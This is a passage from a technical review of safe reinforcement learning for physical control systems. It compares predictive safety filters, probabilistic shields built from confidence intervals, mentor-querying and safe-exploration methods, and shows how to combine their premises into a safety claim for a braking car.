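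The ratio measures disagreement relative to noise. If the noise variance were 0.36 instead, the same disagreement would give a ratio of 0.95, so a noisier plant counts as better known. Averaging over the state variables can also hide high uncertainty about one of them. A drone with twelve state variables gets a ratio of about 11/12, or 0.92, if the ensemble's members agree completely on eleven of them but disagree so widely on the twelfth that its ratio is close to 0.

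For one state variable, the rule for the tube in step 4 simplifies to

next r = |F|r + √ε·σ + e,

where σ is the estimated standard deviation of the noise and √ε is the number of standard deviations that the noise can reach. The last term, e, bounds the error from treating the plant's response as a straight line across the width of the tube. It increases with r, so a wide tube widens faster than a narrow one.

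This formula does not include epistemic variance. UPSi uses doubt to close off some regions and adds no margin for it elsewhere, whereas the braking calculation lowers the speed a little everywhere to account for doubt. UPSi therefore still has a threshold, ξ, but it limits where plans may go, and the filter can steer the plant away before it reaches an uncertain region. Seo and colleagues' filter does the same with a learned value function.

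The terminal set starts as the small region in which an initial controller is known to be safe. If an accepted plan leads from some state into that region, the plant can also be kept safe starting from that state, so the filter adds the plan's whole tube to the terminal set. Later plans can end in the enlarged set, which lets the plant move further from the initial region.

### The assumption that agreement means accuracy

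Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the tube contains every state the plant can reach. The proof needs three assumptions:

- Inside the certain set, no member underestimates the noise.
- Inside the certain set, the combined prediction has negligible bias.
- The plant's response, its noise and the certainty ratio change smoothly, with known bounds on how fast.

A safe plan must also exist at every step. The proof of this also assumes that an initial controller keeps the plant safe and provides enough data to make the model certain there, and that more data only shrink the noise estimates and enlarge the certain set. It further assumes that a controller can hold the whole tube inside the terminal set and that each new tube fits inside the previous one.

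Negligible bias is the hardest of these to defend. Large networks can still all share the same errors, although Frauenknecht and colleagues argue that bias is typically negligible if the networks are large enough. On a wet road, where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², the five networks above still have a ratio of 0.82, so with ξ = 0.7 the plan counts as certain. A tube that allows for three standard deviations of noise assumes braking of at least 5.1 m/s² and permits a speed of 22.6 m/s. The car then hits the obstacle at 10.5 m/s, and neither the tube nor the certainty constraint gives any warning.

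### Results on a pendulum, a cart and a drone

Frauenknecht and colleagues tested the predicted tube by simulating a pole on a cart 100,000 times, and the states always stayed inside it. The model was very accurate, the constants were known and the plant stayed inside the certain set, so the test supports the derivation but not the assumptions.

They then compared UPSi with XMPSC while a controller learned three tasks: swinging up a pendulum without entering a forbidden range of angles, moving a cart 1 m while balancing a pole, and raising a drone by half a metre without tilting it more than 10°. Controllers learned the tasks about equally well with either filter, or with none. They violated the constraints less often with UPSi than with XMPSC, especially in the cart and drone tasks.

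| Task | State variables | Training steps without a valid plan, XMPSC | Training steps without a valid plan, UPSi | Solving time per step, UPSi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 0.56% | 0.04% | 0.04–0.10 s |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 7.15% | 0.75% | 0.27–1.7 s |
| Drone | 12 | 0.65% | 0.42% | 10–26 s |

UPSi also intervened more often, changing 81% to 100% of the drone's commands in the evaluation runs, compared with 0% to 39% for XMPSC, though many of the changes may have been tiny. UPSi found valid plans more often than XMPSC even though it had one more constraint to satisfy. This suggests that keeping the plant in familiar states keeps it out of states where the planner can't find a valid plan.

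The filter used in these tests is a simplified version of the one in the proofs. It leaves out e, uses no feedback corrections, and checks certainty only along the planned path, not throughout the tube. Plans may break the limits at a heavy penalty. A heuristic sets the terminal set, and an engineer has to check by hand that it is cautious enough. The noise allowance was tuned for each task, and the drone's covers only 40% of the modelled noise. If the solver keeps failing until the stored plan runs out, the main controller's command goes through unchanged. Frauenknecht and colleagues say that their simplifications "break the formal guarantees". The experiments show that the certainty constraint helps in practice, and the theorems show that a stricter filter would be safe under its assumptions, but nobody has yet run that stricter filter on these tasks. Even the simplified filter takes at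 least ten seconds to choose a command for the drone, which needs it within a fraction of a second.

### Shields for finite models

If the plant has a finite list of states and actions, most of the computation can happen in advance. The usual model is a Markov decision process, which gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′. Let β(s) be the lowest probability of ever reaching a bad state from s that any controller can achieve. It is 1 in bad states, and elsewhere

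β(s) = min over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) β(s′).

A computer finds β by applying this formula repeatedly until the values settle. A shield then uses β to decide which actions to block.

If the requirement is that nothing bad ever happens, the shield blocks every action that could lead to a state with β above zero. This keeps the plant safe and blocks no action unnecessarily. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that shields cannot keep such strong guarantees on both safety and freedom of action once the requirement allows bad outcomes with some probability.

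Suppose a robot enters room X or room Y with equal probability, each room has a shortcut with an 8% chance of a crash, and the limit on overall crash risk is 5%. Taking the shortcut only in X gives a risk of 4%, which is within the limit, but taking it in both rooms gives 8%. When the robot is in X, the shield has no information about what the robot would have done in Y. Allowing both shortcuts could therefore exceed the limit, while blocking both would rule out a safe controller that takes only one.

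*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) resolves this by making the controller commit in advance. The shield keeps a violation budget y, the probability of a bad outcome still allowed. With each action, the controller assigns a budget v(s′) to every possible next state. No budget may be lower than β(s′), and the average Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) may not exceed y. The robot with a 5% budget can give X 8% and Y 2%, and then take the shortcut only in X.

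The controller may also choose its action at random, and then the limit applies to the average risk over its choices. For example, it could take a 10% risk half of the time and no risk otherwise, which averages 5%. Choosing at random lets the robot use its whole risk budget when no single action would, but it doesn't make the robot safer.

### Intervals for unknown probabilities

All this requires P, which an engineer usually has to estimate. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues replace each probability with a Clopper–Pearson interval calculated from repeated trials. This interval contains the true probability with at least the stated confidence for any number of trials. The shield then computes β and checks the budget using the worst probabilities the intervals allow.

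Suppose an action leads either to state A, with β = 1%, or to state B, with β = 20%, and the remaining budget is 5%. In the following trials, the robot ended up in B a tenth of the time.

| Trials | 95% interval for reaching B | Worst-case risk of the action | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3%–44.5% | 9.5% | Block |
| 100 | 4.9%–17.6% | 4.3% | Allow |
| 1,000 | 8.2%–12.0% | 3.3% | Allow |

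If the probability of B is exactly 10%, the risk is 2.9%. A shield that used the observed frequency would allow the action after ten trials, even though the true risk might be three times as high. With more trials, the uncertainty shrinks gradually, as in the example of the car's speed limit, and the robust shield allows the action and leaves more of the budget for later steps.

The proof that the shield is safe for the unknown process has four steps:

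1. Choose the confidence of each interval so that all of them together contain the true probabilities with, say, 95% confidence.
2. If they do, the true process is one of those the adversary could have chosen.
3. The average budget can't increase from one step to the next, whichever allowed process is the real one.
4. The budget in a bad state is always 1, because β is 1 there. The probability of having reached a bad state is therefore at most the average budget, which is at most the initial budget p.

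The shield always permits at least one action, because the action that achieves β always fits the budget. The result holds during and after training for any controller that takes only permitted actions. However, the intervals themselves may be wrong, which adds to the risk. With p = 5% and 95% confidence in the intervals, the overall chance of a violation could be as high as 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.75%.

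### Outcomes that nobody has seen

A confidence interval can't prove that an outcome is impossible. If an outcome doesn't occur in n trials, the 95% Clopper–Pearson upper limit on its probability is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), which is 3.6% for n = 100. If that outcome is a crash, the shield's calculation has to include a 3.6% risk each time the plant uses the action, which compounds to 52% over twenty uses.

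The intervals must be wider if they are all to hold at once with 95% confidence. A grid of 225 cells with five actions has 225 × 225 × 5, or about 253,000, conceivable transitions, each with its own interval. Each interval then needs far higher confidence than 95%, which raises the upper limit on the probability of an outcome unseen in 100 trials from 3.6% to 15%. Bringing the limit back to 3.6% takes only about 4.4 times as many trials, because the number required grows with the logarithm of the number of intervals.

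To rule out unseen outcomes, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues need an assumption that doesn't come from the data. They can assume either that the engineer knows the transition graph, which lists the states that can follow each state, or that every possible outcome has some minimum probability, say 5%. If 100 trials all lead to the same state, the lower limit on that state's probability is 96.4%, for a single interval at 95% confidence. This leaves less than 5% for anything else, so under the 5% assumption no other outcome is possible. A minimum probability of 1% would require 368 trials, and one in a million would require 3.7 million. A brake hose that bursts once in a million stops violates both the 5% and the 1% assumptions, and a shield built on either would treat the burst as impossible.

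Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared their robust shield with one that treats observed frequencies as exact, using six small simulated tasks and up to 20,000 trials of each action in each state. The robust shield met the required safety probability in all six tasks. The other shield frequently earned high rewards but often missed the required probability when the number of trials was small or moderate. The robust shield's rewards were low at first but, with more trials, approached those of a shield that knew the true probabilities. In one version of Pacman, in which a character collects coins while a ghost chases it, the intervals from small samples were so wide that no shield could meet the requirement.

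Each evaluation had only 15 episodes. Even if all 15 were safe, the true safety probability could still be 78%, so the proof is stronger evidence for the shield than these tests are.

The Pacman task also shows how to keep the number of states manageable. The coins can be arranged in up to 2²⁸ ways, about 268 million, but they don't affect safety. The shield therefore tracks only the positions and directions of the character and the ghost, which leaves 4,624 states.

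### A shield that changes as the controller learns

These trials came from a simulator that could start in any state, however dangerous. On a real plant, collecting them would mean trying every unsafe action many times. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) therefore collect data while the controller learns its task. They assume the transition graph is known but the probabilities are not. Every 1,000 episodes, their method updates the intervals and recomputes the shield.

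This shield allows an action if, under the worst probabilities in the intervals, the plant can still stay safe for the next 100 steps with probability at least 95%. If no action meets this condition, it allows those within one percentage point of the safest. Because the shield has no violation budget, it can allow a small risk at every decision, so meeting the 95% target each time doesn't guarantee 95% safety over the whole run.

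A cautious shield also tends to block the actions it needs data on, because it can't distinguish an action known to be dangerous from one the controller has hardly tried. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the controller take a random action at 5% of steps without consulting the shield. When they restricted these random actions to permitted ones, the controller eventually stopped exploring after the shield had found one acceptable route, and in two of the five tasks it missed better routes. The unshielded actions, about five in an episode of 100 steps, make training itself unsafe.

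They ran each configuration 100 times. With the standard settings, the final controller's episodes were unsafe 0% of the time at a crossroads between a safe road and a more rewarding but risky one, 3.6% on a grid with sinkholes, 3.9% near a gravity well, 4.5% beside a predator and 8.3% for an aircraft avoiding another. Without a shield, 40.1% of episodes were unsafe at the crossroads and 99.2% near the gravity well, despite large penalties for violations. Near the gravity well, the average reward was 8.3 with the adaptive shield, less than half of the 19.9 with a shield that used the true probabilities.

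The aircraft result is above the 5% target. The other aircraft moves at random, so learning its behaviour takes more data, and the shield mostly used its rule for cases where no action is safe enough. Brorholt and colleagues also found that worst-case intervals don't always produce the safest controller. The controller first finds a mediocre route and uses it often, so the intervals along it become narrow. Better routes that it has rarely tried still have wide intervals, so they look more dangerous and the shield keeps the controller on the mediocre one.

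The shield's safety depends heavily on how far ahead it looks. At the crossroads, a shield that looked up to 75 steps ahead allowed the risky road, and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe, the same as without a shield. With 100 or more steps, no episodes were unsafe. Near the gravity well, increasing the lookahead from 6 steps to 200 reduced unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%, but the reward fell from 24.6 to 1.2.

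The standard settings also use intervals without a statistical guarantee. Brorholt and colleagues tried guaranteed intervals based on Hoeffding's inequality, but these sometimes stayed too wide to be useful. For a single outcome unseen in 100 trials, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% upper limit of 13.6%, nearly four times the Clopper–Pearson limit.

### Planner or shield

The choice depends first on whether the plant has a manageable list of states.

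| | UPSi, as proved | Robust shield |
|---|---|---|
| What the engineer must know | An initial safe controller, bounds on the noise and on how fast the response changes, and that agreement among the networks means accuracy | A complete list of states, and either the transition graph or a minimum probability |
| What the proof covers | The state stays within the limits at every step | The probability of a violation is at most p, with a stated confidence |
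| What limits the size of the plant | Solving an optimisation problem at every step | The number of states, and trials for every action in each |

For XMPSC, whose planning problem is similar, Gronauer and colleagues say that computing time is proportional to the cube of the planning horizon and the cube of the total number of state variables, commands and constraints. Doubling that total makes each decision take eight times as long. This is a serious problem for systems that change quickly, but a shield's grid scales much worse. With 50 divisions for each of the drone's twelve state variables, the grid would need about 2 × 10²⁰ states. Ignoring variables that don't affect safety, like Pacman's coins, rarely helps with a drone, because position, speed and tilt all affect whether it crashes. Shields are therefore better suited to choosing among a few options, such as a delivery robot's possible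 routes, and predictive filters are better suited to steering and braking.

The two designs also behave differently where there are no data. Before the first trial of an action, each of its Clopper–Pearson intervals runs from 0 to 100%, so the shield assumes the worst case for every outcome on its list. An ensemble doesn't start from maximum uncertainty, so UPSi may plan for a wet road as if it had data on wet roads.

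The shield has this advantage only if its states include the relevant condition. Suppose that cars skid in 1% of hard stops on dry roads and 20% on wet roads. After 100 skids in 10,000 hard stops on dry roads, the 95% interval for the skid rate is 0.8% to 1.2%. A shield whose states don't distinguish wet roads from dry ones uses the same narrow interval in the rain. If the states do distinguish them, the interval for wet roads starts at 0 to 100%, and the shield restricts the car there until someone has collected data from stops on wet roads as well.

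## Keep the controller learning where it would otherwise hand over

The most serious objection to fallback is that the main controller may never collect the data needed to reduce its uncertainty. It hands over wherever that uncertainty is high, and the backup then runs the plant the way it always does. The plant can therefore stay under cautious control permanently.

In the braking example, suppose the car drives at the backup's 17.3 m/s until the standard deviation of its estimated deceleration falls to 0.5 m/s², which takes three full-force stops. If the road stays clear and the car slows down only by coasting, it learns nothing about its brakes and stays at 17.3 m/s. If it braked only at a tenth of full force, it would need to brake 300 times to reach the same standard deviation.

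The car can easily remove this doubt by testing its brakes at a speed the backup's proof already covers, but the fallback procedure never triggers such a test. Other doubts are harder to remove. To find out how well the tyres grip in a bend at 24 m/s, for example, the car has to take a bend at about that speed.

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) gives an example of a learner that gets stuck. An agent repeatedly chooses among three routes, which cost 12, 13 and 14. The cost of each stretch of road is a weighted sum of three known features, but the agent doesn't know the weights. It starts with the route that costs 13. A natural fit to the costs it observes predicts 14 for both of the others, so it keeps taking the same route and never finds the one that costs 12. A more careful learner would work out that the data imply a cost of 14 for one of the untried routes but don't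 determine the cost of the other, so that other route is worth trying.

Li and colleagues formalize this. At each step the learner receives a case, which an adversary may have chosen. It must either predict the answer to within ε or say "I don't know", and then it sees the answer, possibly with noise. The run fails if even one prediction is wrong. The learner must keep the probability of failure below δ and the number of "I don't know" answers below a fixed bound.

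If there is no noise and the right rule is one of 100 candidates, the learner can simply predict when all remaining candidates agree and say "I don't know" otherwise. Each "I don't know" eliminates at least one candidate, so the learner says it at most 99 times. This is an ensemble trigger with a proven limit on how often it fires. The proof requires the list to contain the right rule, which nobody can guarantee for an ensemble of five neural networks.

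A learner that must never be wrong may have to say "I don't know" far more often than a guessing learner would make mistakes. Suppose the rule to be learned has the form "all of these conditions hold", with the conditions chosen from 40 yes-or-no conditions. A learner that is allowed to guess makes at most 41 mistakes, while one that must never guess can need on the order of a million "I don't know" answers.

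Fallback differs from this setting because, after an "I don't know", the plant carries out the backup's command, so the main controller doesn't see what its own command would have done. Phan and colleagues simulated those outcomes when they retrained their rover, but a simulator can't reveal anything about the plant that its model leaves out. The missing answers have to come from someone who knows them or from safe experiments.

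### Ask when nothing similar has come up

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that, at each step, either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do in that situation. The payoff of a step is the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet, so the chance of getting through the whole run is the product of the payoffs. A high average payoff therefore doesn't guarantee a safe run. If the payoff is 0.9999 at every step, the chance of avoiding catastrophe for 100,000 steps is about 0.005%.

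Regret here is the product of the mentor's payoffs minus the product of the agent's. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality one can see only whether a catastrophe happened. As the run gets longer, the total regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question should both approach zero.

The agent also needs a way to apply what it learns in one situation to others. Plaut and colleagues assume that an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If the two situations are a distance r apart, reusing the action reduces safety by at most L·r, for some constant L.

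This assumption isn't enough by itself. Suppose situations lie on a line from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 sections. Each section has its own correct action out of two, and knowing the answer in one section doesn't help with the others. With L = 1, a wrong action carries a risk of at most 0.005%, and 0.0025% on average. If the agent asks 1,000 questions over a million steps, it has no answer for at least 90% of the situations and guesses wrong in half of those. It therefore takes about 450,000 wrong actions, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−11.25), or about 0.001%, even though the mentor is perfectly safe. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, every algorithm whose share of questions approaches zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

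They get a positive result by assuming that the mentor's rule belongs to a known family that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. One such family is "brake if the obstacle is nearer than c", with c unknown, provided the situations don't cluster too tightly. The agent then works as follows:

1. An ordinary learning algorithm proposes an action.
2. The agent finds the most similar recorded situation in which the mentor chose that same action.
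3. If the distance to it is more than ε, the agent asks, copies the mentor and records the answer.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.
5. It also asks at a few randomly chosen steps, to train the learning algorithm.

The agent can make a mistake only when it acts without asking and its proposed action differs from the mentor's. Even then, the mentor has chosen the proposed action in a situation at most ε away, so the loss is at most Lε. If the learning algorithm makes at most K mistakes, the total loss is at most LεK. A smaller ε reduces the maximum loss per mistake but requires more questions. If n numbers describe each situation, halving ε can multiply the number of questions needed to cover all situations by 2ⁿ.

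Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to agents whose actions determine the situations they meet later. In their motivating example, an agent chooses between two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without help, no agent can tell which is which. Under some older definitions of regret, an agent that chose wrongly would still be considered successful, because from then on it does as well as anyone could in its position. Their paper instead compares the agent's rewards with those the mentor would have earned from the same start.

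The proof assumes that a borrowed action also leads to nearly the same next states as the mentor's own action. A mistake then shifts the probabilities of the next state by at most Lε. Even if such a shift were permanent, it could reduce the reward by at most one unit at each remaining step. The total loss is therefore at most about T times the regret in the catastrophe setting, where T is the number of steps.

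Both the lost reward and the number of questions grow as T to the power (2n+1)/(2n+2), up to logarithmic factors. The table shows the resulting share of steps with a question, ignoring constants.

| Numbers describing a situation | Share of questions after a million steps | Steps until the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ |
| 4 | 25% | 10²⁰ |
| 12 | 59% | 10⁵² |

At ten steps a second, 10²⁰ steps take about 300 billion years. Plaut and colleagues call their bounds "only barely sublinear" when n is large and say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. It also needs an exact measure of how similar two situations are, and it must observe everything relevant. If the mentor can see that the road is wet but the agent's sensors can't detect it, the agent will treat an answer the mentor gave on a dry road as a close match.

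The choice of mentor matters. The backup controller could be the mentor, since it always has a safe command. But the theorem guarantees only that the agent will do about as well as its mentor, so a car that learns from a backup that drives at 17.3 m/s will learn to drive at that speed. The objection is answered only if the mentor is more capable than the backup, like a test driver who knows how hard the car can brake. Plaut and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Kosoy in which the agent can outperform its mentor, as long as the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. That result requires finitely many states and possible worlds.

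### Sample behind the safety check

Without a mentor, the controller has to experiment. It can do this by posterior sampling if every draw first passes the safety check of a Simplex switch:

1. Draw a model from the posterior and compute the command that suits it.
2. Check whether the next state would be in the backup's recoverable set R for every allowed disturbance.
3. If so, carry out the command. If not, run the backup.
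4. Update the posterior with the command that the plant actually carried out and the measured result.

The certificate then holds for any sampling distribution, even one that changes over time or comes from a badly wrong posterior, because the Simplex proof covers every sequence of commands the main controller could propose. The plant stays in R with probability 1. The engineer can therefore combine sampling with fallback and doesn't need to truncate the posterior to a box of weights, which Lechner and colleagues did.

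Often the check relies on a set of plausible plants that contains the real one with, say, 99% probability. The whole run is then safe with at least that probability, however many draws it includes, because a fixed set that contains the real plant does so for the entire run. If the set shrinks as data arrive, there must be a 99% probability that every version of it contains the real plant.

All of this requires the check to be sound, meaning that it never accepts a command that leads out of R. Suppose a learned check wrongly accepts one unsafe command in a thousand, and the controller proposes unsafe commands at 1% of its steps. At ten steps a second, the chance that at least one unsafe command gets through in an hour is about 30%. Safety then depends again on the distribution of the draws, and a controller rewarded for speed may learn to propose the unsafe commands that the check accepts.

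Learned backups raise the same problem. *RECREG* (2026) trains a task controller and a backup at the same time, and replaces the task controller's actions based on the current estimate of where the backup is safe. Its theorem assumes the backup already meets the safety requirement from every starting state, which is hard to justify at the start of training.

A sound check can also remove most of the exploration. In the braking example, the car draws a deceleration a′ and proposes a speed of √(100a′). If the check limits the speed to 17.3 m/s, only draws below 3 m/s² pass, which is 0.13% of them. Setting the limit to the speed that is safe with 99% probability doesn't help, because that speed comes from the 1% quantile of the posterior, and 99% of draws lie above that quantile however much the car has learned. The car still drives at the limit nearly all the time, so the draws have almost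 no effect on its speed.

Random choices are more useful where every option is safe. Suppose the car brakes with a random force, between zero and full, whenever it slows down on a clear road. The information from a stop is proportional to the square of the force, and that square averages a third of its maximum. About nine such stops give as much information as three at full force, which reduces the standard deviation to 0.5 m/s² without any extra risk from the obstacle.

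Regret bounds don't carry over unchanged when a check is added, because the check changes which data is collected. The usual proof relies on the sampled controller continuing to visit states where its model's predictions are uncertain, but with a check, the backup acts in some of those states instead. If the sampled controller always tries to take a bend at 24 m/s and the check always prevents it, the posterior for that bend stays wide and the loss recurs in every episode. A loss of 1 per episode adds up to 10,000 over 10,000 episodes, whereas square-root growth would give about 100.

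Part of the argument still holds if the planner includes the check when it computes the best controller for the sampled model. The controller and check then form a single controller, and the sampled and real plants again have the same distribution given the data. But this bounds regret only relative to the best controller that passes the check. If the check is very strict, that controller may be little better than the backup.

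*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a safety filter does not reduce long-run performance if it is permissive enough, but does not establish how quickly the controller reaches that performance. In two simulated navigation tasks, a filter that simulated the outcome of each command allowed no violations, and the controller eventually earned at least as much reward as unfiltered controllers. A filter based on a learned value function reduced violations considerably but did not prevent them all.

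### Explore everything that can be reached safely

A check keeps experiments safe but doesn't ensure that they are informative. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, guarantee both, for a plant that nobody can reset. Their method uses a Gaussian process to maintain a set of plausible models, which contains the real plant at all times with probability at least 1 − δ. The plant starts in a known safe set, and the method repeats three steps:

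1. Find a plan that respects every limit and ends in the safe set under all plausible models. Under at least one of them, it must also pass through a point where the models disagree by more than a threshold.
2. Carry out the plan, and discard the models that the measurements contradict.
3. Stop when no such plan exists.

The plant may never reach the uncertain point, because its response is unknown. Prajapat and colleagues show that the controller learns something in either case. If the real path stays close to the planned one, the controller collects measurements near the uncertain point. If the path deviates, the model must have been wrong somewhere along the way, and the controller has collected measurements there.

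A plan is informative only if the deviation is large enough. Suppose the model and the noise together cause an error of at most 1 cm per step, and each step multiplies existing errors by at most 1.1. After ten steps, the plant can be at most 1 + 1.1 + … + 1.1⁹ ≈ 16 cm off. If the deviation is larger, some step must have had an error above 1 cm. After 50 steps, the plant can be almost 12 m off, so long plans need a much higher threshold.

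With probability at least 1 − δ, the plant never breaks a limit and exploration ends after a bounded number of rounds. By then the planner can use essentially every controller that is safe by a chosen margin and connected to the initially known safe controllers by a continuous series of safe ones. If a bridge vibrates dangerously when a car crosses at 20 m/s but not at 15 or 25, a planner that starts with only 15 m/s known to be safe will never discover that 25 m/s is also safe.

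Learning everything would waste time, so a second version, SageDynX, learns only what the task requires. It compares the reward it could earn under the most favourable plausible model with the reward it can count on, and stops exploring when the two are close. In the braking example, if the plausible range runs from the 1% to the 99% quantile of the posterior and the test stops average 6 m/s², the range of speeds after ten full-force stops is 23.0 to 25.9 m/s. An engineer who accepts a gap of 3 m/s can end the tests there, while a gap of 1 m/s takes 90 stops. This follows the general pattern of the theorem, in which dividing the tolerance by three requires at least nine times as many rounds.

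SageDynX replans as soon as it has an informative measurement, without first returning to the safe set, but it always keeps a checked path back to it. Prajapat and colleagues report that in tests on car racing and on drone flight with aerodynamic effects, SageDynX quickly approached the best possible performance without compromising safety.

The guarantee requires more prior knowledge than a Simplex switch does. The engineer must know bounds on the noise and on how complicated the plant's response can be. A controller must also exist that can keep the plant in the safe set, and steer it between any two states there, under every plausible model. For SageDynX, the engineer must already know the plant's response inside the safe set to within a small error.

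Real implementations also replace the infinite set of plausible models with samples. Vignola and colleagues compared three ways of drawing 30 models for their method, which likewise requires plans to be informative. Two led to no observed violations, and the third led to small ones in the task of swinging up a pole on a cart. They also found that if the information threshold is very high, no safe plan can meet it, so the requirement switches off early and the controller soon behaves as if it had never had one.

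### Let doubt set the amount of caution

When no proven backup or trustworthy set of models is available, a controller can still act more cautiously where it is more uncertain. *RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) trained a one-tenth-scale car to drive fast off-road. The car started with a low speed limit, which rose only as an ensemble of networks became confident about the outcome of driving faster. Because the car keeps driving at speeds close to those it is uncertain about, it collects data that a controller would miss if it always handed over when uncertain.

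The method judges an action by the average of its worst outcomes. Suppose one network predicts a certain reward of 10, and another predicts an 80% chance of 10 and a 20% chance of a crash, which has a reward of 0. Combining the two predictions equally gives a 10% chance of a crash, so the average over the worst tenth of outcomes is 0. Calculating that average for each network separately and then taking the mean would give 5. The car is therefore more cautious when the networks disagree.

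On the real car, the method had two failures during training, both below 2 m/s, while a standard learning method had four, two of them at higher speeds. The method also ended up faster, at 3.3 m/s compared with 2.9 m/s. In simulation on flat ground, failures fell from 287 to 69, or to 108 without the rising speed limit. Stachowicz and Levine say they don't aim to provide a true safety constraint.

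*Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to safety critics, which are networks that predict the total future cost of an action, such as the number of hazards the agent will hit. A conservative critic inflates these predictions everywhere, so the controller can no longer distinguish dangerous actions from merely unfamiliar ones. The paper's Uncertain Safety Critic adds more caution where its predictions are more uncertain. It estimates this uncertainty from the gradient of the prediction with respect to the weights, much as the Laplace approximation does. The extra caution grows with the logarithm of the uncertainty, and doubles if the predicted cost is above average.

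Training is also meant to reduce the critic's uncertainty. For the most uncertain training examples, it adjusts the critic's predictions towards a weighted average of the costs of similar examples with lower uncertainty. This collects no new data. If the nearest low-uncertainty examples come from dry roads, the critic's uncertainty about a wet road will fall without any new information about wet roads.

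During training, the new critic reduced the cost in one task by nearly 40% compared with a learner that had no safety mechanism, but the cost of 6.0 still exceeded the budget of 5. Its predictions also showed more clearly where the hazards began, and the error in its cost gradient was 83% lower than a plain critic's. Bethell and colleagues then ran each trained controller ten times. The table gives the average cost per run.

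| Task | Budget | No safety mechanism | Conservative critic | Uncertain Safety Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal, 9 hazards | 1 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Reach a goal, 20 hazards | 5 | 41.8 | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| Press a button, 8 hazards | 5 | 71.4 | 7.9 | 15.9 |
| Press a button, 14 hazards | 5 | 31.3 | 14.1 | 13.6 |
| Move a robot arm to a target | 5 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Run within a speed limit | 0.1 | 69.8 | 16.0 | 0.2 |

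The new critic had a lower cost than the conservative one in five of the six tasks. In the button tasks, its controller pressed the right button every time, while the conservative critic's controller did so 70% and 80% of the time. But the new critic's controller exceeded the cost budget in four tasks, in two of them by about a factor of three or more. Costs also varied so much between runs that ten runs give only a rough ranking.

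The method does not ensure that the cost stays below the budget. If the critic predicts too high a cost for an action, the controller samples random variations of it and takes the one with the lowest predicted cost, even if that is still too high. The budget also limits only the expected cost, which is the weakest guarantee in the first section.

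## Assemble the safety claim and test it

To put a fallback controller on the road, an engineer has to combine a proof, a calibrated trigger and test results into one claim about the whole system. In the braking example, the claim could be that the car hits a stopped obstacle in at most one trip in 1,000.

Suppose the car drives at 15 m/s and measures distance with a learned camera network. A trigger calibrated on past camera faults hands over to full braking. As calculated earlier, the car can hold its speed only while the estimated distance is at least 41 m. The claim then depends on six premises:

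| Premise | In the car | Evidence for it | How its failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant model and disturbance bounds | The brakes always deliver at least 3 m/s² | Full-force stops with worn tyres, heavy loads and wet leaves | A hard stop with a lower deceleration |
| Recoverable set | The car can stop from 15 m/s within 37.5 m | A proof, and test stops from the edge of the set | A stop that takes longer than 37.5 m although the brakes deliver 3 m/s² |
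| Sensors the backup needs | Full braking works without the camera | Test stops with the camera unplugged | A backup that stops working when the camera fails |
| Timing of the switch | The car starts to slow as soon as the trigger fires | The longest delay measured with the computer fully loaded | A longer delay in the log |
| Soundness of the trigger | It misses at most 5% of camera faults | Scores recorded at past faults | A large camera error without an alarm |
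| Similarity to calibration | The mix of faults is the same as in the calibration runs | A comparison of weather, roads and times of day | New kinds of fault, or a change in how often the trigger fires |

A small error in the timing can cause a crash. If the brakes need 0.3 seconds to build up pressure, the car travels another 4.5 m before it slows. With the weakest brakes the proof allows, it could hit the obstacle at 5.2 m/s. The engineer would have to raise the minimum distance from 41 m to 45.5 m.

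Missed faults are the hardest failures to notice because, unless there is an accident, the car's log looks like that of an ordinary trip. The engineer needs a second instrument that measures the true distance to find them. If 1% of trips carry this instrument and 2% of trips have a fault, it takes about 295,000 trips to collect the 59 faults needed to support a 5% miss rate with 95% confidence.

Several premises can also fail for the same reason. Heavy rain can block the camera's view, weaken the brakes and produce faults that the calibration runs didn't include. The engineer therefore can't multiply the premises' probabilities as if they were independent, but can add their chances of being false to get an upper limit on the chance that at least one is false. If each of the six premises has at most a 1% chance of being false, the probability that all six are true is at least 94%, however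 their failures are related.

### Where the uncertainty estimate enters the proof

How much the claim depends on the uncertainty estimate varies from design to design.

| Role of the uncertainty estimate | Example | Guarantee | Premise most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None in the proof; it only affects performance | Simplex with an added uncertainty trigger | Safe at every step, for every allowed disturbance | The disturbance bounds |
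| Calibrated detector | The fallback planner of Sinha and colleagues | Safe for a whole run with a stated probability | Similarity to calibration |
| Bound on the model, from an ensemble | UPSi, as proved | Safe at every step | Agreement among the networks means accuracy |
| Bound on the model, from counted trials | The robust shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues | Probability of a violation at most p, with a stated confidence | The list of states includes every relevant condition |
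| Restriction on what may be sampled | The box of weights of Lechner and colleagues | Safe at every step, for every draw | The plant has no noise and the engineer knows its response exactly |

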